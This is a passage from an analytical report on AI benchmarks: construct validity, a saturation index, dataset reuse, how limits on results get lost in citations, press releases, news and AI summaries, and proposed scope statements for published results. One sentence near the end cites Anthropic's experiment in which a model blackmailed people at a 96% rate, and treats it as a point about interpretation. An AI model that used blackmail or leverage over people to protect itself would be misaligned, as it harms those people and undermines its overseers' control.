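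About half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence or argument that the benchmark measures its construct, and 32.4% gave a human baseline. Bean and colleagues also report that 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting but, according to the counts in their appendix, this group consists mostly of 119 benchmarks that the reviewers judged realistic in themselves. The authors compared their results with results from a more realistic setting, such as doctors using a model in practice, in only 23 cases. Evidence linking test scores to performance at work is therefore rare, even in papers whose authors took validity seriously.

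However, the original authors mostly didn't overstate their results. The reviewers judged that the claims fitted the authors' own definition in 435 cases and didn't in 18, and pairs of reviewers agreed 93% of the time. Claims can easily fit a vague definition, so this is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems. Still, it is consistent with much of the widening happening later. In 253 cases, compared with 196 where they did not, the authors presented their benchmark as covering only part of the construct they had defined, and a later writer who gives only the benchmark's name and a score omits that limit.

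*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites the review's counts and concludes, more harshly, that the lack of construct validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading". On a web page about the project, Bean and colleagues themselves write that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters". The counts don't establish either claim, because they describe what authors wrote in their papers, and a good benchmark can come with a poor paper. One example from the review is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Its creators did no error analysis and kept no hidden questions in reserve, yet Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid for grade-school mathematics. They object only when people treat its results as evidence of logical reasoning.

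### An index of saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied what happens to benchmarks once developers use them. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers had published since 2022. From these they kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had reasonably current leaderboards, then added others to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. The final 60 include GPQA, GSM8K, TruthfulQA and SWE-bench.

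They count a benchmark as saturated when noise could explain the differences between the leading models. To measure this, they take the score of the first model, $s_1$, and of the fifth, $s_5$, and divide the gap by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{m}}, \qquad \text{index} = e^{-R^2}$$

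Here *m* is the effective number of questions. If the first and fifth models tie, *R* is zero and the index is 1. As the gap between them grows relative to the noise, the index falls towards zero. Akhtar and colleagues label values from 0.01 to 0.3 "low", values from 0.7 "high", and values from 0.9 "very high".

Akhtar and colleagues set *m* to the square root of the number of questions, *n*, although one would expect them to use *n* itself. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. If *m* were *n*, the largest benchmarks would have such small standard errors that they would hardly ever count as saturated.

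This choice has a large effect. Suppose that a benchmark has 500 questions, the best model scores 93% and the fifth scores 90%:

| Effective number of questions | Standard error of the gap | *R* | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √500 ≈ 22 | 8.3 points | 0.36 | 0.88 | High |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 1.70 | 0.055 | Low |

The scores are identical in both rows. Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their results depend on the setting by switching to the full number of questions. The order of the 60 benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% kept their label. The index is therefore good evidence that one benchmark is more saturated than another, but poor evidence of how many are saturated.

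Neither setting gives sensible labels for every benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts, the first- and fifth-ranked models score 11.4 points apart. With the square root of the number of questions, *R* is only 1.23, below the 1.96 that Akhtar and colleagues require before they treat two models as different. With all 2,500 questions, *R* would be about 8.7, well above that threshold. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the five best models score between 98.2% and 99.2%. The index with the default square root is 0.92, or "very high". With the full number of questions it would drop to about 0.14, or "low", although the models have almost nothing left to gain.

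The formula also treats the two scores as independent. But all the models answer the same questions, so a sample that happens to be easy raises both scores, and the noise in the gap between them is usually smaller than the formula estimates.

A benchmark can get a high index even when its best scores are far from the ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, gets 0.99 although the leading models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and accept that better models may separate the scores again. LiveBench isn't saturated in the stricter sense, which also requires the best systems to be near the ceiling.

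### Age, size and hidden test sets

With the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The share with high or very high saturation was 42.9% among benchmarks no more than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five years, a trend that isn't statistically significant by itself. Age had a more consistent effect when Akhtar and colleagues included all the properties in one statistical model, so it probably does matter. It isn't a substitute for checking current scores, though, because many of the newest benchmarks were already saturated by this measure.

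Age also explains some differences that might look like the result of good design. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were on average 16 months younger. The 40 benchmarks with documented flaws were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also about 21 months older. The flaws may have helped models score highly, or people may have had more time to find flaws in the older benchmarks.

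The number of questions was the other consistent factor, with larger tests less saturated. Part of this result follows from the index's formula, since more questions reduce the standard error and therefore the index, even if the models' scores don't change. Using more questions still helps distinguish similar models, but the result isn't an independent finding about how benchmarks age.

The most surprising claim is that keeping the test questions private gives little protection. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and they advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Suppose that none of the four had been saturated, which would be the best possible result for secrecy. If secrecy made no difference, the chance that four benchmarks picked at random would all come from the 31 unsaturated ones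 is

$$\frac{31 \times 30 \times 29 \times 28}{60 \times 59 \times 58 \times 57} \approx 6.5\%.$$

On a simple count, even a perfect record would have missed the usual 5% threshold for significance, so the data can't show that privacy fails. Hiding the questions mainly protects against leaked answers, and any fixed test will still saturate as honest progress brings good models' scores close together.

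For the same reason, Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation isn't always a defect. If a benchmark is valid, scores near the top mean that models can do the task. A saturated test of simple word problems is still useful to a school that wants to know whether a model can solve them, but not to a buyer choosing between two leading models. A benchmark that still separates models may be measuring something other than what its name suggests. TruthfulQA has an index of only 0.55, with 6.7 points between the first and fifth models, but Ren and colleagues had found that its scores largely follow general ability.

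### Datasets borrowed from other tasks

Researchers were using tests for new purposes long before chatbots. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how often they did so between 2015 and 2020. They used Papers With Code, a catalogue of papers and datasets that volunteers and an automated search kept up to date. For each research task, such as face recognition or machine translation, they calculated what share of the papers relied on datasets from another task:

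$$\text{borrowing} = \frac{\text{papers using datasets from other tasks}}{\text{papers using datasets from other tasks} + \text{papers using the task's own}}$$

This part of the study covers 960 datasets and 133 tasks. In the median task, 57.8% of dataset use involved datasets borrowed from other tasks. The figure was 71.9% for computer vision and 27.4% for natural language processing.

Image generation is an extreme case, with only 7.49% of papers evaluating their programs on datasets made for that task. Many used ImageNet, a collection of photographs made to test whether a program can recognise and locate objects. Showing that ImageNet works well for recognition does not show that its photographs are a fair standard for judging artificial pictures.

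Researchers borrowed datasets from other tasks even when they had alternatives made for their own. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets in use had been made for that task, but researchers used these less than famous datasets from elsewhere. Koch and colleagues suggest that a good result on a well-known dataset gives a paper more credibility, even where a less familiar one would fit better. Datasets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the dataset use they recorded.

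Koch and colleagues are careful not to call borrowing a fault. Shared datasets have helped methods spread, and good ones are expensive to make. Their data also don't separate researchers who adapt a dataset to its new task, for instance by adding labels, from those who use it unchanged. Unchanged reuse seems riskier, but the study can't show how common either practice is or how many of the results were wrong.

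### A review of the critics

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 studies from 2014 to 2024 that discuss the shortcomings of benchmarks. Its seven authors all work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and wrote partly for regulators, since the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several places.

They grouped the criticism under nine headings, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, commercial incentives and gaming. In one study they describe, a program detected collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy, but it had learned to recognise the drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. The original score was correct for the images tested, but it would have misled a hospital that wanted to find untreated patients.

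The review also describes how a benchmark can become a standard without anyone deciding that it should. Its creators publish it together with a new model, the model becomes popular, and other researchers test on the same data to compare their results. Eriksson and colleagues therefore warn policymakers against using citation counts to decide which benchmarks to trust. They conclude that benchmarks can't yet be the only or main source of the assurance policymakers want about AI systems.

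That conclusion is reasonable, but the review can't be used to estimate how common the problems are. Eriksson and colleagues started with well-cited critical papers, then followed their references and later citations. They included only work that was mainly about the limits of benchmarks, so every study in the collection reports problems. This is a good way to find out what can go wrong, but estimating how often it happens requires a sample that wasn't selected for reporting problems, like the one Bean and colleagues used.

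The review also shows how easily a figure can change when one survey cites another. Eriksson and colleagues write that, according to Koch and colleagues, more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains. The original figure, 71.9%, is a median across vision tasks. It measures the share of dataset uses that involved borrowed datasets, not the share of datasets that were borrowed, and the borrowed datasets may have come from another vision task rather than another field.

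### From benchmarks to readers

None of these surveys shows whether anybody was misled. A missing definition makes misreading easier, and a saturated leaderboard makes small differences easy to overrate, but a reader may know better or not care. Researchers would have to find out what a reader took a score to mean and compare it with what the evidence supported. To establish harm, they would also have to show that the mistake changed a decision.

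Benchmark developers often can't supply this information. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. Several didn't know how others were using their work, or whether anyone was. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but couldn't tell whether other developers had adopted it. Those in industry based their own safety decisions on deliberate attacks on the model, records of real use and user feedback, not on published benchmarks.

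Five people recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media can't represent a whole field. But Li and colleagues also cite earlier interviews by Hardy and colleagues with people who use benchmarks in their daily work or have decided not to. These people were generally aware of the limitations, and many considered benchmarks an insufficient basis for decisions. So the practitioners closest to a product may be harder to mislead than the counts of missing definitions and tests suggest. The findings from those interviews can't be extended to journalists, investors or regulators, who seldom run the tests themselves and usually read about scores in someone else's summary.

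## How scope is lost in citations, news and summaries

In February 2026 OpenAI reported on an audit of 27.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* then reported that "at least 59.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks are flawed". The audit's figure amounts to 82 tasks, whereas 59.4% of the whole benchmark would be 297.

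The 82 tasks are about 16% of the benchmark. That is a minimum, because the other 362 tasks may have flaws too. But the figure of 297 was implausible. If 297 tasks had rejected correct solutions, only 203 would have been sound. Claude Opus 4.5 had passed about 404 tasks, so it would have had to pass about 200 of the flawed ones.

OpenAI stated the limit in the same sentence as the 59.4%. But its post gives no figure for the whole benchmark, so a journalist who wanted one had to multiply 0.276 by 0.594. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro in July, it put an estimate for the whole test, about 30%, in the subtitle, and The Decoder reported it correctly. The subtitle may have helped, since a hurried writer could copy the figure without calculating anything, but two articles are too few to show that it did.

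Other writers also kept the limit in the first case. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that the 59.4% applies to an audited subset of tasks that models often failed, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* does the multiplication. Both are long technical works, whereas The Decoder's item is a few short paragraphs.

### How citations turned a hypothesis into a fact

An error like this does little damage if later writers go back to the source. The neurologist Steven Greenberg studied a case in which many apparently didn't. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traces a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres contain abnormal amounts of beta amyloid (a protein known from Alzheimer's disease) or related molecules. Greenberg searched PubMed for every English-language paper that addressed the claim, and found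 242 papers containing 675 citations about it.

Of the ten papers with original data, four supported the claim, all from one laboratory, and six had data that weakened or refuted it. Three of those six, from independent laboratories, together reported no affected fibres in 28 of 35 patients. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten, although nobody had argued against the critical data.

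A related claim was that the protein builds up before other damage appears. One early paper had suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it for the unqualified claim that the deposits come first, so the hypothesis came to be stated as fact through citation alone. Greenberg found 27 papers that made some version of this claim, with 37 citations in support. Nine of those citations were to papers that contained nothing about the order of events.

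In Greenberg's network, review articles spread the main claim much further than new data did. If a review cites four experiments and 50 later papers cite only the review, 200 chains of citation lead back to the same four experiments. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations in the network grew sevenfold, while the number of such chains grew 777-fold, to more than 220,000. Of these, 63% ran through a single review. The number of chains exaggerates how many people judged the claim independently, and a reader who meets the claim everywhere gets the same mistaken impression.

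Greenberg's study covers one claim, so it can't show how often such things happen, and it included no experiments to test whether the claim is true. Others have found similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes 51 follow-up studies of an operation to remove tumours that have spread to the lungs. An article questioning whether the operation works received only two citations in that literature. The writers are critics of the evidence for the operation, which may have influenced their account of a "feeding frenzy" of mutual citation. Outside medicine, *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced often-repeated statistics on food and water through thousands of documents, looking for citation chains that end in a document that gives no source for the claim or doesn't contain it.

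### Exaggeration that starts in the press release

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) looked for the source of exaggeration in science news, which is often blamed on journalists. They compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the original journal articles and 668 news stories. Without judging whether the science was right, they counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the article, for example by turning a correlation between wine and cancer into a claim that wine causes cancer.

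| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories after an exaggerated release | Share of news stories after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to change behaviour | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

For claims about causes, 92 news stories followed an exaggerated press release and 169 followed one that wasn't exaggerated. The percentages imply roughly 75 exaggerated stories in the first group and 30 in the second. So journalists added some exaggeration of their own, but about seven in ten exaggerated stories followed a release that was already exaggerated. Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility on scientists, who usually approve the releases before universities send them out. Exaggerated releases didn't get significantly more coverage.

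The study is observational. Press officers and journalists may independently exaggerate some findings in the same way, in which case more careful press releases would help less than the table suggests.

Greenberg's main evidence and that of Sumner and colleagues come from biomedicine, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to AI. Benchmark reports have no obvious counterpart to an animal study, and an AI company often publishes the research and the advertisement on the same day, with no peer-reviewed article to compare them with. Scope is probably lost in the same way, though, since writers in any field copy from the most convenient text. Anthropic had already widened a claim from the Claude Opus 4.5 system card in its customer announcement, before any journalist wrote about it. The slow growth of Greenberg's citation network may be less relevant to AI. The claim he traced had more than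 a decade to spread, whereas new AI models produce new scores every few months. Those scores could expose a false claim sooner, but they can also make a true claim false before others cite it.

### What language models leave out of a summary

Many readers now learn about research from language models' summaries. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected ten models' summaries of scientific abstracts and articles, 4,900 in total. They checked them for three changes that broaden a conclusion: from the past tense to the present, from the people or quantities studied to a whole category, and from a finding to a recommendation.

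One of the original texts reported that a weekly dose of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people on certain other treatments or none. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 omitted the dose, the period and the comparison, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion. The summaries contained many more, and an instruction to avoid inaccuracies usually made things worse:

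| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, simple request | The same, when told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared some of the models with experts who had summarised the same 100 medical articles for a journal's digest. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, while the models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of a broad conclusion. The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability, as researchers often do. For ChatGPT-4o in the table, 65% against 20% is 3.25 times as likely, but the odds are 7.4 times as high (65/35 divided by 20/80).

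The test is strict, because a change of tense counts even if it does no harm. Changing "lowered" to "lowers" is usually harmless for a drug, since one that lowered blood sugar last year will probably lower it next year. The strictness seems justified for AI results, because a summary written in spring 2026 saying that language models "cannot" play the ARC-AGI-3 games would have been wrong within months.

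The study tested models from March 2025 or earlier, so its rates are weak evidence about the models people use now. The finding that an instruction to be accurate can backfire may be just as dated. The method is still useful, because anyone can apply it to a current model.

### Kwa's prediction about the hype machine

Thomas Kwa, who had tried to correct misreadings of METR's time horizons, told MIT Technology Review in February 2026 that the "hype machine" would strip out the caveats whatever METR did. Later accounts of the time-horizon chart, including accounts of that article, allow a rough check of his prediction.

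One website has a summary, labelled as AI-written, of Huckins (2026), *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*. It explains that the hours measure how long tasks take humans, and it gives the range of two to 20 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but it omits the 50% success rate and wrongly says METR is part of MIT. AInauten's digest of the article, which has the same title, wrongly describes the graph as a bar chart of how many replication and hacking tasks a model can solve, so it could not preserve any caveats about the actual graph.

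Kevin Roose's New York Times article, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted, did much better. It explains that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace and that the tasks come from programming and AI research. It also quotes Nathan Witkin's harsh criticism. But it describes the horizon as the length of task an agent could complete "reliably", and never mentions the 50% success rate. The commentator Derek Thompson wrote an essay about misunderstandings of the chart and quoted a METR employee who said that people were reading too much into it, but most of his analysis is available only to paying subscribers.

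Several caveats reached large audiences, so Kwa was wrong if he meant that all of them would disappear. The success rate fared worst, perhaps because it's easy to drop. "Tasks that take people five hours" sounds complete without it, and a writer who leaves it out has to replace it with something, usually a word like "reliably" or "can". The limit on jobs is a separate statement, and newsworthy enough for a journalist to make it a story. These few examples aren't a sample, so they can't show how often any caveat is lost.

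They also can't test the more interesting half of the prediction, that METR's choices make no difference. Testing that would require varying the wording at the source and seeing how journalists report it.

### A trial that changed the press releases

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested changes to the wording of health press releases. Nine British press offices sent them releases just before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned 312 releases to four groups. For one group, they suggested wording for the headline and main claims that matched the evidence, such as "may increase" for a correlation and "increases" for an experiment. For another, they suggested an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and the control group got only a trivial change, such as "drink"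 for "beverage". The press offices could accept, edit or reject the suggestions. Coders who didn't know which group each release belonged to then examined 2,257 news stories.

The randomised comparison found little benefit from suggesting better wording. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had suggested changes and in 52% when they hadn't. This difference was statistically significant and came mainly from the group with both changes. The main claims matched the evidence in 62% of stories with suggestions and 60% without, and explicit statements about causes appeared in 15% with suggestions and 10% without. Neither of these differences was statistically significant.

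Grouping the stories by what the press releases actually said shows a much stronger association. The main claims in the news matched the evidence 67% of the time when the release's main claims did, and 39% of the time when they didn't. An explicit statement about causes appeared in 20% of stories when the release included one, and in under 1% when it didn't. But these groups weren't randomised, so careful press offices may also have dealt with more careful journalists or had easier studies to describe.

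The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Many control releases were already careful, and press offices rejected some suggestions, so the groups ended up much alike. If the stronger comparison were entirely cause and effect, the randomised one should show

$$\text{expected difference} = \text{difference between releases} \times \text{effect on the news}.$$

| | Difference between releases | Apparent effect on the news | Expected difference | Observed difference |
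|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline wording | 6 points | 28 points | 1.7 points | 4 points |
| Main claim wording | 9 points | 28 points | 2.5 points | 2 points |
| Explicit statement | 23 points | about 20 points | 4.6 points | 5 points |

This check is rough because the percentages come from slightly different sets of releases. It shows that the weak randomised results are about what one would expect if journalists follow the release, but those results are too imprecise to prove that they do.

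The trial also found no sign that caution reduces news coverage. Releases with and without suggested wording made the news equally often (55%), and releases that contained an explicit statement made the news more often than those that didn't (66% against 52%). Press offices seem to have been growing more cautious already. The share of draft releases about observational studies that contained explicit caveats had risen from under 10% in 2014 and 2015 to over 30% before the researchers suggested any changes. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) also reports that overstated causal claims became less common after the earlier research.

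This is fairly good evidence that what the source says can matter, at least for health news. It also supports a weaker version of Kwa's pessimism, because even when the release contained an explicit statement, four out of five stories left it out.

### Where to write a limit

The trial suggests putting a limit into the main claim, and not only into a separate caveat. The evidence for this is weaker than the gap between 67% and 20% implies, because many stories had suitably worded claims even when the release didn't. Suitable wording in the release appears to raise the share of stories with such wording by 28 points, while a caveat in the release appears to raise the share with a caveat by about 20. A separate caveat is still worth including, since stories almost never contained one unless the release did, and it doesn't seem to put journalists off.

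Stating the scope in the main claim wasn't enough to preserve it for the 59.4% figure, though. A writer could replace "the audited problems" with "the benchmark's tasks" and still have a sentence that looked complete. A safer choice is a figure that stays true when someone copies it with only the benchmark's name, such as "At least 16% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks have flawed tests." This figure is less striking than 59.4%, which may be partly why authors don't always lead with such figures.

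Some results, such as METR's "4 hours 49 minutes", don't include a success rate. METR could instead lead by saying that the model fails roughly half the time on test tasks that take people about five hours. It would be hard to shorten that sentence into a claim that the model does such tasks "reliably". That this would work for AI news is a guess, because Adams and colleagues tested only claims about cause and effect, though they expect their findings to hold for other kinds of limits.

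## What a report should record when a result is published

A headline has room for one or two limits on a result. The full report should record the others in a scope statement, where later readers can find them. This statement covers what the result supports, what it doesn't support and under which conditions. A good one has nine items.

### Nine items and the misreadings they prevent

The statement starts with the construct and its definition. Developers have cited GPQA scores as evidence of reasoning, but readers can't judge that claim without knowing what the developers mean by "reasoning". Bean and colleagues advise authors to name the parts of the construct that a test leaves out. If people disagree about what a term means, authors can at least state something it excludes, such as repeating a memorised answer in the case of reasoning.

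The report should next record where the tasks came from and what the researchers excluded. Otherwise, readers may mistake a TruthfulQA score, which comes from deliberately difficult questions, for an error rate in ordinary use. For an audit, the report should record which part of the benchmark the auditors examined, a detail The Decoder omitted when it reported OpenAI's 59.4% figure.

A report should give the test's version number and a date so that readers don't compare scores from different versions, such as SWE-bench Pro before and after Scale AI repaired it. Evaluators who alter a published test should also describe the change. For example, OpenAI's o3 report used an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) accept that such changes can improve a test in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests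 of chemical and biological capabilities, but outsiders can't follow the changes without good documentation.

A report should also record the protocol and the computing budget, because a score can depend heavily on them, as GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 did. Reports on dangerous capabilities also have to state which safeguards were active, because a model that refuses to answer gets a low score, which readers may mistake for a lack of knowledge.

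A claim that a model beats the average human means little unless the report says who the humans were, how many took part and whether they had the same tools as the model. TruthfulQA's human score, for instance, came from one person. If there is no human baseline, McCaslin and colleagues want developers to explain why and offer another point of comparison.

A report should record both the margin of error and what it covers. According to Executive Gov, NIST treats accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on similar questions as separate measures that need different calculations. A narrow margin for the fixed set doesn't show that the model would do as well on new questions.

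A report should record the claims a result supports, in enough detail that somebody could dispute them, and the unsupported claims that readers are likely to make. For Anthropic's blackmail experiment, a useful entry would be that the 96% figure isn't an estimate of how often the model would blackmail anyone in real use. A general warning that results may not carry over to other settings would also be true, but readers could easily skip it.

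Finally, the authors should state the conditions under which the result would no longer hold. Without them, a reader might still cite the low ARC-AGI-3 scores of spring 2026 as current. Authors can't predict how long a result will last, but they can name the events that would call for a new test, such as a new generation of models or the publication of the answers. In a related item, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they registered those conditions in advance.

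### Records of a benchmark

Some of these items describe the benchmark and others describe a particular result. The people who build a benchmark can record once where its tasks came from, but the people who run it need to record the model version, prompt and budget for each result, because these can change. GSM8K shows why readers need both records. Its creators gave their model a calculator so that arithmetic slips wouldn't count as failures of reasoning. Bean and colleagues would have preferred the calculator to be part of the benchmark, because scores can now differ with the setup. A reader can't tell from a description of GSM8K alone whether a later model had a calculator.

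The best-known early formats document datasets and models rather than individual results. Datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed, describe how people built a dataset and what they meant it for. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, describe a model and include its test results. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) finds both insufficient for today's general-purpose models. Datasheets have no place to record how a particular model performed on the data. Model cards do, but the original guidance predates these models and doesn't require developers to link each claimed ability to a benchmark, a prompt and a metric.

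In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) drew up 46 criteria for judging a benchmark's design, code, documentation and upkeep. The criterion that matters most for scope is whether the authors describe how people should or shouldn't interpret a score. At least two reviewers examined each of 24 benchmarks, gave it up to 15 points per criterion and averaged the points for each of these stages. Most of the benchmarks didn't report statistical significance or make their results easy to replicate. The averages can hide a lack of guidance on interpretation. The design stage has 14 criteria, so a benchmark that fully met 13 of them but had no guidance on interpretation would still average 13.9, well above the 10 points that Reuel and colleagues consider reasonably good.

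*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) introduces a short form for benchmark creators, with fields for the goal, audience, data, metrics and known limitations. Another field, "Out-of-Scope Uses", is for applications or interpretations that misrepresent the benchmark. The form has no field for the version of the test or for what would make the card out of date.

The checklist by Bean and colleagues goes further into validity. Its eight parts run from defining the construct to justifying the choice of tasks and metrics. For example, authors who reuse old data should report how scores on the new benchmark compare with scores on the original. Bean and colleagues don't expect anyone to satisfy every item. They suggest publishing the completed checklist as an appendix with a reason for each skipped item, which lets readers tell a deliberate choice from an oversight.

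These formats record little about what people will do with a model's answers. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) shows why that matters with a trial of language models as medical assistants. The models identified the right condition 95% of the time from complete case descriptions written by doctors. When members of the public consulted the models in conversation, the figure was 34%, no better than for people without a model.

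Raman and colleagues divided this fall of 61 points into steps. Accuracy was 83% with a single message written by a patient instead of a doctor, and 64% with a conversation of several messages. They attribute the last 30 points to people making the final decision themselves. A better benchmark could include patients' messages and longer conversations, but no set of questions can show whether people follow good advice. The analysis covers one trial, and the separate figures for patients' wording and for conversation depend on the order of the steps, so it is more useful as an example of the method than as a measurement of medicine in general.

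On their proposed form, confusingly also called a BenchmarkCard, the test's designers record who wrote the examples, whether each example contains all the necessary information, and whether the model's answer counts as the final decision. A hospital then adds a column on whether each assumption holds there. In the trial, most answers in that column would have been no.

### Records of a result

Dhar and colleagues designed a short template for summarizing a model's results. It lists the languages and types of input tested, and gives the metric and prompting method for each score. They tried to fill it in for three models using public documents. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they couldn't determine the metric or the prompting method for any of the 13 scores they listed. The developers of OLMo 2, an open model, had reported safety as a single average over six datasets, which could hide a bad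 result on one of them.

The summary format also has no field for defining what a benchmark measures. The completed summaries list GPQA under "General Knowledge" for Qwen3 and under "Reasoning" for Gemini, and the format does not require an explanation for the difference.

STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is much more demanding. It has 28 questions, some of them alternatives for different kinds of test. Developers should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, which makes it harder to call a worrying score harmless after seeing it. They should also report notable disagreements about what the results mean. If a detail could help an attacker, they can leave it out, show it to an independent body and publish a statement from that body. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation, so a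 poor test could meet every criterion.

The US government's guidance on benchmark evaluations is voluntary and still provisional. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced an initial public draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST took comments until 31 March and doesn't appear to have issued a final version as of early December. The final version may appear under the new name of the centre that wrote the draft, which has changed from CAISI to CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

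Smith (2026) writes in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the centre's draft advises evaluators to document the construct and how they will use the results. It also advises them to record whether each benchmark measures the construct directly or is only a proxy, and to avoid claims beyond its intended scope. The advice from the international measurement network, NAAIMES (2026), covers less of this and leaves out the interpretation of results. It refers evaluators of AI agents to the NIST draft and other documents.

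The other formats compare as follows:

| Format | Subject | Useful items | Missing or weak items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetterBench, by Reuel and colleagues | A benchmark | Human and random scores; how to interpret a score | Versioning, which the authors advise but don't score |
| BenchmarkCards, by Sokol and colleagues | A benchmark | Data source; limitations; out-of-scope uses | Test version; conditions for expiry |
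| Checklist, by Bean and colleagues | A benchmark | Definition; excluded aspects; reused data; uncertainty | Test version; conditions for expiry |
| Healthcare card, by Raman and colleagues | A benchmark | Who wrote the examples; who makes the decision; which outcome counts | Test version; uncertainty |
| EvalCards, by Dhar and colleagues | One model's results | Languages; metrics; prompting; outside risk assessments | Definitions; human baseline; uncertainty |
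| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Results on dangerous capabilities | Safeguards; human baseline; uncertainty; falsification | Test version; a list of unsupported claims |

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) connects the two kinds of record in a public database. A reader who sees the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, can trace it to the accuracy that Artificial Analysis reported on MATH-500, a smaller set. The database also shows which details are missing, but it doesn't grade anyone for leaving them out.

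### A scope statement for 4 hours 49 minutes

METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is a good test of the nine items because METR has published enough about its method to fill in nearly all of them.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Construct | The difficulty of software and research tasks that the model can complete, expressed as the time skilled people need for them |
| Task source and exclusions | About 170 self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity; none requires repeated exchanges with a person |
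| Version | Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's original suite, before version 1.1; estimate as of January 2026 |
| Protocol and budget | Repeated attempts without human help; a program scores each as a success or failure; METR would add the agent software and the token budget |
| Human baseline | Skilled professionals who were new to the project; successful attempts only; researchers' estimates for most of the longer tasks |
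| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which doesn't cover systematic errors in the human times |
| Claims supported | The model can complete some tasks of this kind that take people hours; it is far ahead of models with horizons of a few minutes; the estimate can serve as one point in a long-run trend |
| Claims not supported | It can work alone for five hours; it reliably completes shorter tasks; it can do a software engineer's job; it is better than a model with a horizon 10% or 20% shorter; its horizon is similar in other kinds of work |
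| Conditions for withdrawal or revision | METR changes the suite or corrects its calculation; better timings show that the long tasks are shorter or longer than estimated; many tasks turn out to be faulty or leaked |

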